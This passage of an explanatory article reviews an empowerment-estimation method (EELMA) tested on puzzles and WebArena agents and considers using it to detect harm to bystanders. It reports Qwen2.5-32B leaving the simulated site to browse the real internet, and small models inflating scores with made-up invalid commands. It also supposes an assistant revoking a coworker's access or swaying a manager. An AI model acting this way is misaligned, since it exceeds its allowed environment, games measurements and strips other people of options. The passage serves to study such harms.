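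Song and colleagues checked EELMA on text versions of a grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. When they paraphrased the observations, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits on the grid and 0.13 on the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 for direct counting. However, their appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits for the paraphrased puzzle, where the true average is 0.295, which is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.13.

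They then applied EELMA to WebArena, a set of simulated websites, with four models from 2024 and 2025. On three of the four kinds of site, models with more empowerment did better at their tasks, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping sites showed no such relationship. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, which could be due to chance with so few points.

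The failures are useful to know about when measuring harm. Qwen2.5-32B scored high on the Reddit tasks partly because it left the simulated site in about 40% of its attempts and browsed the real internet. In a customer-service test that all the models nearly always failed, the smaller ones scored higher because they made up invalid commands and got a variety of error messages. These commands affected what the models saw next but didn't help them.

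EELMA was better at identifying important moments. In one test, the agent had to find a password on a hidden page before it could use an administrator's account, and GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure also suggests how large the errors are.

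### Applying the method to bystanders

Song and colleagues measured only the agents' own influence. In principle, one could use the same method to measure the influence of a bystander, such as a coworker, by recording what they do and what they see afterwards, once with the trained assistant and once with the reference. A sudden fall in the coworker's score might mean that the assistant had changed a password or revoked their access.

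This would take a lot of data. Song and colleagues collected 800 to 1,600 attempts for each of their text games and found that about half of a dataset was enough for a stable estimate. Even half of the smallest dataset is 400 attempts, and no real colleague would try to book a room that many times, so other language models would have to play the bystanders. The models' behaviour would also have to vary, or they would have no effective empowerment to lose. Errors of about 0.1 bits could also hide small losses.

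The score would also have the same problem with error messages. A colleague might score quite high even if the calendar refused every request with a differently worded error message, and would still have nowhere to meet. As Song and colleagues acknowledge, the score also leaves out influence over other people's beliefs and decisions, so it wouldn't show that an assistant had talked the manager out of listening to her colleague.

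In software, counting the options directly is often easier. Suppose the manager asks her assistant for a room at three o'clock, and the office has three rooms and four bookable hours in the afternoon. A developer can count how many of the 12 slots remain free, then have simulated colleagues try to book meetings and record how many succeed. Running the same request in an empty office gives the single-user baseline. If the colleagues have their own assistants, the measures from delegation games can help the developer tell poor alignment from poor cooperation.

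The existing tests cover parts of this. Disempower-Grid includes a bystander but doesn't involve language, and in the office tests of 26 language models, everyone who talks to the assistant is one of its users. The calendar test would need at least one colleague who never talks to the assistant and only finds out later which rooms are left.
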